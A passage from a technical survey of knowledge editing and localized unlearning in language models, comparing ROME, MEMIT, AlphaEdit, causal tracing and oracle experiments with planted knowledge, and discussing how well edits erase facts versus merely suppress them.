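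The edits also affected free-form text. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text in which he invented the first vaccine. Its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, placed him in astronomy both before and after the edit. But ROME changes a fact in only one direction. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

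ROME's edits worked best when made at the last subject token, and they carried over to paraphrases best when made in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this agreement with causal tracing as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store the facts.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME handles one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods and spreads each change over several MLP blocks. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT replaces ROME's strict constraint with a squared error, which makes it possible to solve for a whole batch at once. If $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ the corrections they need, the update to each block, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it, is

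$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

This formula trades off storing new facts against preserving old ones, and the damage to old facts accumulates over many successive batches of edits. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this with a projection like those some unlearning methods use to protect retained inputs. The projection removes any part of the update that would act on a sample of existing keys, the columns of a matrix $K_0$.

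After 2,000 edits to Llama-3 8B, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 99% of cases, compared with 66% for MEMIT. Its protection of existing knowledge is only approximate. Existing keys leave few directions completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is below 0.01.

### Does causal tracing pick the right layer?

When Meng and colleagues compared editing with tracing, they averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether tracing an individual fact shows where to edit it. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these facts, tracing effects peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

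For each fact, they ran ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.5. They compared this with the share of the lost probability that causal tracing recovered at the same layer, restoring five MLP blocks at a time.

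If editing works best where the fact is stored, the tracing effect and the rewrite score should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained only 94.8%.

These figures for ROME make tracing look slightly worse than it is. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict among the other layers. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects how poorly edits to the last layer worked.

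But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, on a single layer and on five neighbouring layers, and tracing could have helped more with these. They also varied the goal of the edit, in case inserting a falsehood was the wrong test. For each goal, the table shows a method for which tracing added the most.

| Goal of the edit | Method | Variance explained by layer | With tracing added |
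|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Produce the answer given after noise | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erase the fact | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Strengthen the fact | Fine-tuning, five layers | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Give the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

Erasing is the goal closest to unlearning. For this goal, the choice of layer left more than a third of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounted for almost none of that remainder. Tracing helped most with the last goal, which copies the set-up of causal tracing: noise is added to the subject, and the model must still give the true answer. Even for that goal, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose one.

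The result held for GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the reason can't simply be that every layer holds part of every fact.

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model's representations carry a fact during a run, whereas someone editing the model needs to know where changing the weights will have the desired effect. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what other layers have added. They guess that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they leave testing it to others.

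Causal tracing was still partly useful, because it correctly pointed to the last subject token, where ROME works best on average. The experiments cover only short factual prompts, models of up to six billion weights and edits to MLP blocks. A high rewrite score shows that the model now gives the new answer, but it doesn't show that the old fact is gone.

### Is a successful edit evidence for a location?

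Researchers often edit a candidate location and treat a change in the model's behaviour as proof that they had the right place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) constructed a case in which this reasoning fails.

Wang and Veitch started with an existing method for making a model more truthful, which they applied to Alpaca-7B. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. Doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

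However, the probes and the pushes come from the same activations. A head with a poor probe will also tend to get a poorly estimated push, so the random heads may have failed only because the edit was bad. A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each location. Wang and Veitch approximated it by training the edit to favour truthful answers over false ones. For a set of heads $S$ in one layer, the edit adds

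$$\langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h\, b_h$$

to the residual stream, where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer and $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$. The optimiser learns the directions $b_h$ and the vector $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input.

With these better edits, the 16 selected heads did about as well as fine-tuning the attention output matrices throughout the model. But random sets of 16 heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the fine-tuned model, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

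"One head" slightly understates what the edit uses, because $a$ can draw on every head in the layer even when the edit acts through only one. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency, and it may be easier to steer from anywhere than a particular fact. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, a single counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit alone isn't evidence for a location. To count as evidence, the edit must at least beat equally well-tuned edits elsewhere.

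Meng and colleagues compared ROME across layers and tokens, so their evidence was stronger than if they had only shown that ROME worked. But they compared averages, and Hase and colleagues found that the pattern didn't hold for individual facts.

### Looking up a fact and extracting it

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they blame the method of localisation rather than localisation itself. Causal tracing and attribution patching both score components by their effect on the output. They argue that this favours the late stage of recall, which extracts the answer, over the earlier stage, in which MLP blocks look up the fact. Editing the extraction stage might block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently worded question could still retrieve it. They therefore edited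 the lookup stage.

Their first dataset contains 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They treated the MLP blocks in those ranges as the lookup blocks. Some attention heads also affected how the model represented the sport, but they left these out because earlier research had attributed most of the lookup to MLP blocks.

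CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so they used path patching in two steps. First, they corrupted the direct path from each head and MLP block to the output, and classed a component as an extraction component if this had a large effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Then they corrupted the paths from earlier MLP blocks to these components, and selected the blocks for which this changed the logit difference by more than 0.02. The second step finds blocks that affect the answer through what they supply to the extraction components.

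The team fine-tuned only the selected components so that the model would give new answers, with additional losses to preserve other facts and general text prediction. For comparison, they trained components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, random components, random MLP blocks, all MLP blocks, and the whole model. The lookup, tracing and random selections contained the same number of weights.

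Most methods did almost equally well on the prompts used for training, but their results differed when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions. In questions about 16 or 64 athletes who had been assigned wrong sports, models with edited lookup blocks picked the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way. They also did clearly better than all the others on multiple-choice questions about edited CounterFact facts.

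For the relearning test, the team retrained each edited model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, as much as 63% of the forgotten information came back, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. In the models edited with causal tracing, probes could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers.

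In a separate test, Guo and colleagues made a model forget every basketball player's sport without teaching it a new one. The first two columns give accuracy on the original type of prompt, and the third gives accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions about basketball players.

| Components trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
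| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 100.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 99.8% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Lookup blocks | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 99.4% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 98.5% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

After unlearning guided by attribution patching, the model still gets most of the answers right when the questions are multiple-choice, even though the unlearning appears to work perfectly in the original question format. This strongly supports the claim that some localisation methods lead to superficial forgetting.

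The evidence for editing lookup blocks rather than training without localisation is more mixed. In the basketball test, training the whole model reduced multiple-choice accuracy to 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and left MMLU accuracy less than two points lower than lookup edits did. In the relearning test on individual athletes, Guo and colleagues describe the whole-model, all-MLP and random baselines as "competitive" with lookup edits. So a poor choice of components can make forgetting shallower than choosing none. The large advantages of a good choice came in multiple-choice questions about individual athletes and CounterFact facts.

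The extraction explanation also fits attribution patching better than causal tracing. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks and 9% of those in the lookup blocks, while causal tracing selected 30% and 36%, respectively. Since causal tracing evidently didn't miss the lookup stage, its poor results need further explanation. Perhaps editing only part of that stage leaves the rest able to supply the fact.

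When the team instead taught the models that every player of one sport plays golf, most methods did about equally well, and lookup edits were only slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. Relearning can't distinguish the methods here, because a model that relearns the sport of half the basketball players can reasonably generalise to the others. It didn't distinguish them on CounterFact either, where no edited model regained more than 7%.

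These facts are also unusually simple. An athlete's sport has three possible values, and the forget sets of individual facts had at most 64 members. The researchers also had to work out the lookup blocks by hand for each dataset. For CounterFact, they selected blocks by their effect on one right answer and one wrong one, and a capability such as planning a cyberattack has no obvious equivalent of those answers.

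### What else an edit changes

ROME's formula predicts which other facts an edit will disturb. If another fact has the key $k$, the block's output for it changes by

$$\Delta k = \frac{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

The damage therefore depends on how closely the two keys match, after $C$ has discounted the directions that most keys use.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that a similar measure predicts how much editing one fact changes a model's output for another. Their measure of entanglement is the cosine of the angle between the two facts' residual-stream vectors, taken at the last subject token in the last of the layers that causal tracing identifies as important. They tested it on 1,000 pairs of facts per model, across three models and five editing methods, including ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. The rank correlation between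 entanglement and the size of the change was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for a measure that compares gradients.

The team chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which probably makes these correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. A change in the output also isn't always harmful. But the warning is useful because it needs only a partial run of the model for each fact and is available before any edit. The facts at risk aren't always related in meaning to the edited fact, so a test set of obviously related facts can miss them.

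AlphaEdit's projection doesn't protect all the neighbours. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3 8B preferred the correct answer for similar subjects in 89.5% of the CounterFact tests before editing and 67.9% after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got almost the same figure after editing, 69.0%. The guarantee covers only the keys in the sample, which may not include a neighbour's key.

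Suresh and Hariharan also tried AlphaEdit on other models and with more edits. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3, possibly because their MLP blocks have a different design. After 5,000 edits, the share of new answers retained fell to between 48% and 49% in all four models tested, about what choosing at random between the old and new answers would give. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits had used up the free directions. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's return to 98% after 10,000 edits, though they acknowledge that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. Llama-3 8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

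Facts about the same subject are harder to edit separately. ROME takes its key from the last subject token, before the prompt names the property, so the Space Needle's city and its architect have practically the same key. If the keys are identical, a second edit completely replaces the first value, and the model keeps the first fact only if the new value happens to include it. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports this failure when two related facts about one subject are edited, and attributes it to the similarity of their keys.

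Editing smaller units may help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) edits individual neurons instead of a whole matrix. In one of its examples, ROME and MEMIT led the model to give wrong answers about a subject's date and place of birth, while the neuron-level edit left both intact. But the neuron-level edit also changed fewer weights, so this example doesn't show that the neurons were the right ones.

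Editing a fact about a subject can cause wrong answers to other questions that mention that subject. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested an edited GPT-J on prompts that contained the subject but asked about something else. The model wrongly gave the inserted answer in more than half of cases. On questions about another property of the subject, a model edited with ROME gave the inserted answer an average probability of 48.4% and the correct one 3.3%.

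Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Mask to Rule Them All* that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in the model. They think the edited block adds such a strong signal to the residual stream that later attention layers focus on it and give little weight to the original fact. This would also explain why ROME succeeds at so many layers. In GPT-2 XL, the original answer had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, while the inserted answer had an average probability of 86.6% after a ROME edit.

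To test this, they looked for a single set of weights that all edits depend on. They made thousands of separate ROME edits and trained one mask to switch off a small share of the edited matrix so that the model would again give the original answer a higher probability. In GPT-2 XL, a mask covering 10% of the matrix reversed 82% of edits that it hadn't been trained on. For MEMIT, a mask covering 4.5% of one edited matrix reversed 74%. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate of new edits fell from 98% to 38%.

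The mask wasn't trained on the facts in the test set, so it can't have memorised their answers. It may have learned which answers are common, since the test edits involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training edits. But in 77% of the ROME tests, the model's top prediction was again the same as before the edit, which would be surprising if the edit had erased the original facts.

The old facts may have survived in the edited matrix or in parts of the model that ROME doesn't change. In either case, editing a model to give a false home address wouldn't reliably delete the real one.

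## If the storing weights were known exactly, would unlearning work better?

Unlearning that changes only selected weights can work poorly for two reasons. The localisation method may have selected the wrong weights, or changing the right weights may work no better than changing others. Tests on ordinary models can't distinguish between these reasons, because nobody knows exactly where the models store their knowledge. Comparing attribution methods shows only whether the methods agree. Researchers therefore put new knowledge into weights they chose beforehand.

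### Planting sentences in known places

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used four models trained on older text and 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of Covid-19. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, picked a random 0.1% or 1% of its value vectors and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then ran localisation methods on the trained model and measured recall, the share of the chosen vectors that each method found.

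They also tested the methods on 505 passages that Pythia-6.9B had memorised in its original training. Nobody knew where the model stored these passages, so they switched off the neurons that a method selected for one passage and measured how much less accurately the model reproduced that passage and the others. In the table, every method selects 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, and the planted sentences occupy 0.1% of the value vectors.

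| Method | Planted vectors found | Accuracy lost on the target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, nearly all-or-nothing | 82.3% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Learned mask, continuous | 71.0% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Size of activation | 59.5% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.6% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

All the methods did far better than chance. Chang and colleagues think learned masks did best because this method evaluates many neurons together instead of one at a time. The planted test probably understates every method's recall, because some of the chosen vectors may not have helped memorise the sentence, and a method that correctly left those out would score lower.

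None of the methods could isolate a single passage, though. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's recall of other addresses, and similar interference occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. If the neurons are shared, no method could remove one text by switching off whole neurons without damaging related texts.

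### Located weights against random ones

Finding the right weights helps unlearning only if training those weights gives better results than training others. Lee and colleagues first tested existing localisation methods on models that had learned TOFU's invented authors in the usual way, with all the weights trained. They tried to remove 10% of the question–answer pairs from a Llama model with eight billion weights and an OLMo model with seven billion. Three methods each selected 10% of the value vectors. One uses the size of activations, and the other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use the retain set as well as the forget set. They then ran NPO on only the selected vectors and compared the results with NPO on a random 10%.

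A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that unlearning for longer usually means forgetting more and retaining less. Lee and colleagues therefore compared whole trade-off curves. If $\theta_o$ is the original model and $\theta$ the unlearned one, they tested the blends

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o + \alpha\,\theta$$

for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For each blend, they measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer someone must supply before the model can complete the rest. If a model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. They plotted retention (extraction strength on the retain set) against forgetting (one minus extraction strength on the forget set) and took the area under the curve, so a larger area means a better trade-off.

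Their other measure is TOFU's forget quality, which comes from the statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. They measured it at the point where the model retained 95% of its original utility. Values closer to zero are better.

| Vectors trained | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
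| Size of activation | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best in every column. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to score value vectors, which may have put them at a disadvantage. But when they ran WAGLE as designed, on 80% of individual weights in Llama, a random 80% still did slightly better on area (0.536 vs. 0.532) and clearly better on forget quality (−11.40 vs. −13.54). With RMU instead of NPO, or with only 5% of vectors, WAGLE had a slightly larger area but worse forget quality than random selection.

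These results raise the possibility that restricting unlearning to certain weights helps mainly by limiting how much the model changes. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar case for restriction, arguing that keeping parameter changes small is an efficient way to preserve utility. Its method learns which weights to freeze as training proceeds, but the argument does not require the trainable weights to be the ones that store the knowledge.

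For image classifiers, however, Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) found in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* that using the forget set to choose weights worked better than always choosing the deepest or the shallowest layers. Those fixed choices either forgot well or preserved accuracy, but didn't do both. Layers chosen in advance are a different baseline from random weights, though, and forgetting the labels of some training images is a different problem from removing facts from a language model.

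### Unlearning with the answer supplied

Perhaps the three methods simply chose badly, and perfect localisation would have helped. To find out, Lee and colleagues created models with a known location:

1. They trained all the weights on the retain set, producing a model that had never seen the forget set.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by training the planted vectors (the oracle condition) and once by training a different random 10%.

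They repeated this with five random seeds and four losses: NPO, RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The table shows the average area under the trade-off curve.

| Loss | Llama: oracle | Llama: random | OLMo: oracle | OLMo: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
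| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

The averages never differed by more than 0.007, and random vectors did better in half the comparisons. Forget quality also showed no clear difference, with all 16 p-values above 0.3. On a second dataset, which contains synthetic phone numbers, email addresses and other personal records, the areas were 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors (p = 0.44).

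A high p-value doesn't prove that two conditions are equal. Results varied from seed to seed by 0.01 to 0.03, so the experiment could have missed a small advantage. It would probably have detected one large enough to justify the effort of localisation.

It may seem odd that training the wrong vectors works so well, but the arithmetic of an MLP block allows it. Suppose that learning a fact added a vector $\delta$ to the value vector $v_1$, which has the coefficient $m_1$ when a prompt mentions a certain author. Another value vector in the same block, $v_2$, has the coefficient $m_2$ on that prompt. An optimiser that can only change $v_2$ can subtract $\frac{m_1}{m_2}\delta$ from it, and the block's output becomes

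$$m_1(v_1 + \delta) + m_2\left(v_2 - \tfrac{m_1}{m_2}\,\delta\right) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2$$

This is exactly what the block produced before it learned the fact, but $\delta$ is still in $v_1$. The cancellation is imperfect on any prompt where the two coefficients have a different ratio, so it can cause collateral damage. But an optimiser can reduce that damage in many ways, because it has thousands of vectors to adjust.

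Lee and colleagues also considered the objection that the optimiser may not use the right location even when given it, because all four losses leave it free to choose the final values of the weights. They therefore tried a more direct target in the Llama model, minimising the squared distance between each layer's MLP outputs and those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the forget set. Training the random vectors reproduced these outputs about as well as training the planted ones.

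Matching the outputs of a model that never learned something doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) therefore uses relearning tests after a similar matching procedure to check whether a capability is absent or only suppressed. Lee and colleagues ran no relearning test, so their experiment can't distinguish a model that has lost $\delta$ from one that still contains it but cancels its effect.

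### Separate weights for separate people

Boglioni and colleagues did include a relearning test in LACUNA, and they kept the forget and retain data in different weights. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the individual weights, with no overlap. They excluded the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. A training text about someone in a group could change only that group's weights. Ordinary text, which made up more than half of the training data, updated all the weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and the other three the retain set.

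They did this with OLMo models of one and seven billion weights. Both models scored about as well on general benchmarks after training as before. When the researchers gave each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough of the personal details to be useful.

With the location known, the researchers could measure localisation precision, which is how well an unlearning method concentrates its changes on the weights that hold the forget set. Let $F$ be the set of those weights and $s_i$ a score for how much the method changed weight $i$. The measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals

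$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i = s_j), \qquad i \in F,\; j \notin F$$

for randomly chosen $i$ and $j$. Suppose, for example, that the scores are 5 and 2 for two weights in $F$ and 1, 3 and 4 for three weights outside it. The 5 beats all three outside weights and the 2 beats only one, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.67. A method that ignores location would get 0.5.

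The team tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex and SimNPO. SimNPO is a version of NPO that adjusts for answer length and doesn't need the original model for comparison. They also tested an oracle that could change only the weights in $F$, using a simple loss that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table gives results for email addresses. "Still correct" is the share of tokens in the addresses to be forgotten that the model still predicted correctly.

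| Method | Precision, 1B | Still correct, 1B | Still correct, 7B | Change in MMLU, 1B (points) | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −1.8 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

The oracle's precision is high by design because it can't change anything outside $F$. It presumably falls short of 1 because some of the permitted weights hardly moved. The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex also partly result from the design. LACUNA scatters the planted weights at random, so every matrix contains roughly the same proportion of them, and choosing whole matrices or modules can't separate them from the other weights. The more informative finding is that these methods were no more precise within the components they edited.

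SimNPO could have changed any weight, and its AUC of 0.515 means that its changes were almost unrelated to where the data was stored. This is even though the scoring was generous, keeping each method's highest AUC across several definitions of $s_i$. Some definitions took account of the direction in which each weight had moved when the model learned the data.

The best evidence for the oracle is how little it damaged the larger model's general ability. SimNPO lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of personal data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5. The oracle also gave the retained answers a probability of 99.9%, while the probability MemFlex gave them rounds to zero, even though MemFlex does just as well on the 7B measures in the table.

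The researchers made the task easier by always putting different kinds of data in the forget and retain sets, because some methods performed badly when both sets contained the same kind. A model that had to forget some people's email addresses, for example, never had to keep other people's, so a method could do well partly by making the model worse at giving email addresses in general.

### Leakage after relearning

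The oracle also did best on the relearning test, in which models were trained further on other invented people. Models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex then leaked a large share of the forgotten email addresses. Those treated with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those treated with the oracle leaked the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise changes erase knowledge that imprecise ones only hide.

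The other results, however, suggest that high precision isn't necessary for resisting this test. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant as the oracle, although its precision was about as low as it had been for email addresses. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. For driver's licences, SimNPO and the oracle leaked the same profiles, which suggests that some details are hard to remove whatever the method.

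The test is fairly gentle. It reuses the procedure that taught the models to answer questions, which trains only small adapters in the last two blocks. If unlearning suppressed a fact in an early block, this training might never undo the suppression. An attacker who can change every weight could recover more.

LACUNA also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues relied on, a random set of weights of the same size. The oracle differs from SimNPO in its loss and in how many weights it can change, as well as in which ones. Since the three forget groups together hold 15% of the eligible weights, perhaps the same loss applied to any 15% would have protected MMLU equally well. The results show that unlearning can work very well when confined to the right weights, but not how much of the success came from choosing those weights.

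### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing where the knowledge is stored, but Boglioni and colleagues conclude that it helps a great deal. The two findings may be compatible for two reasons.

One explanation is that the studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention, and on that measure, cancelling $\delta$ is as good as removing it. A relearning test could distinguish the two, because further training might disturb the cancellation and let the fact reappear.

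The two experiments also differed in what else the planted weights contained. Lee and colleagues had already trained every weight on the retain set before planting anything. Their settings also list a weight for the retain loss during the planting stage, so the planted vectors were probably also trained to preserve the retained answers. If so, many of them were conflict components, and knowing their location would have offered little protection. In LACUNA, the retained people's details went into other weights, which the oracle couldn't change. The separation was incomplete, since ordinary text could update any weight, but it was much greater than in the TOFU experiment.

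This reconciliation is an interpretation, and neither team tested it. The experiments also used different models, losses, amounts of training and units of storage (whole value vectors in one, single weights in the other), and any of these differences could matter.

A direct test would use two versions of the LACUNA models, one where the retained people have their own weights, as they do now, and one where they share weights with the people to be forgotten. It would apply the same loss to the known weights and to random sets of the same size, then measure both the trade-off and the leakage after relearning. Ideally, relearning could change the whole network.

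If separate storage explains the oracle's success, changing the known weights should give a better trade-off only in the first version. If the main benefit is real erasure, changing them should cause less leakage in both versions. If changing random weights works just as well throughout, the oracle's success in LACUNA must have come from its loss or from the small number of weights it changed.

### Concepts that a model learned by itself

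Researchers know where planted knowledge is stored, but it may be unlike what models learn in ordinary training. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked instead for existing knowledge with an unusually clear location. They converted value vectors into rankings of tokens and searched for vectors whose top tokens all related to one concept. One vector in Llama 2, for example, promotes "Harry", "Pot", "Hog" and "wand". GPT-4 scored the candidates first, and the researchers then reviewed the best ones by hand. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

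They then added random noise to each candidate vector and kept the vector only if the model's answers about that vector's concept changed a lot while its answers about five other concepts stayed similar. At least about three-quarters of the candidates passed. The resulting benchmark, ConceptVectors, has 285 vectors, with 105 from Llama 2 and 180 from an OLMo model. Both models have seven billion weights.

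The researchers applied several unlearning methods to each concept. They also ablated the concept's vector by adding noise and then running gradient ascent on that vector alone. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2. "Top tokens kept" is the Jaccard overlap between the vector's top tokens before and after. The other two columns show how similar the model's answers are to its original ones, where 1 means identical.

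| Method | Top tokens kept | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| NPO with a drift penalty, value vectors only | 0.983 | 0.245 | 0.303 |
| MEMIT, adapted to remove facts | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Ablating the concept's vector | 0.022 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning changed the answers drastically but left the concept vectors almost intact, even when it could change only value vectors. This would be expected if counteracting a vector is usually easier for the optimiser than rewriting it. The benchmark examines only one vector per concept, so fine-tuning may still have removed the knowledge from other places.

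Changing a single vector out of roughly 350,000 cut the similarity of the model's answers about the concept to its original answers by about half, while ablating a vector for another, randomly chosen concept left them nearly unchanged. That is a large effect for such a small edit, but the paper's claim that it "removes the knowledge" is too strong. The answers changed less than with any other method in the table, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that other weights probably hold information about the concept too. On ordinary questions, MEMIT separated the concept from other topics much better.

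The ablation withstood jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, better than fine-tuning did. For ten concepts in Llama 2, ablating the vector could keep the similarity score for answers about the concept at 0.05 or less while the score for answers about other concepts stayed at 0.7 to 0.8. Fine-tuning methods that preserved other answers equally well left the concept far easier to extract. In a model unlearned with gradient ascent and a drift penalty, two of the jailbreak prompts raised the average activation of the concept vectors from 2.14 to about 3.1. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks reactivate knowledge that unlearning suppressed. But the same prompts also raised the activation in the original model, from 2.50 to between 3.3 and 3.6, so the effect isn't specific to suppressed knowledge.

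The selection of concepts also favours ablation. The researchers left out any concept without a clear vector of its own. They kept only vectors that passed a noise test, then ablated them with noise of the same strength, so the ablation was bound to have an effect. They describe the result as an upper bound for their benchmark. The benchmark shows that exact localisation can improve unlearning for some natural knowledge, but not how much of a model's knowledge this applies to. PISCES, a later method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, extends the approach to features spread over many value vectors.

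### Is planted knowledge like ordinary knowledge?

When training can update every weight, the optimiser determines where new information is stored, and it may build on what the model already knows. When an experimenter picks the weights at random, the optimiser no longer determines the location. Lee and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings carry over to ordinary models. They chose 10% of the vectors partly because the model then learned the forget set about as well as when all the weights were trained, but two models can learn a text equally well and store it differently. In LACUNA, models trained without masks memorised more of the personal data, so the masks did constrain training.

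How well unlearning works also depends on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on 20,000 simple stories, plus either 100 stories repeated 128 times or 100 repeated stories with strings of random tokens attached. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons responsible for the repeated material and switched them off. This removed the random strings effectively and did little damage to the models' general ability. With the natural stories, it removed less and did more damage.

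Ghosal and colleagues suggest that memorised natural text shares mechanisms with general language ability. In a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient descent doesn't reach a solution that separates the two, even when one exists. The proof's assumptions won't hold exactly in a real transformer, but the result agrees with their experiment.

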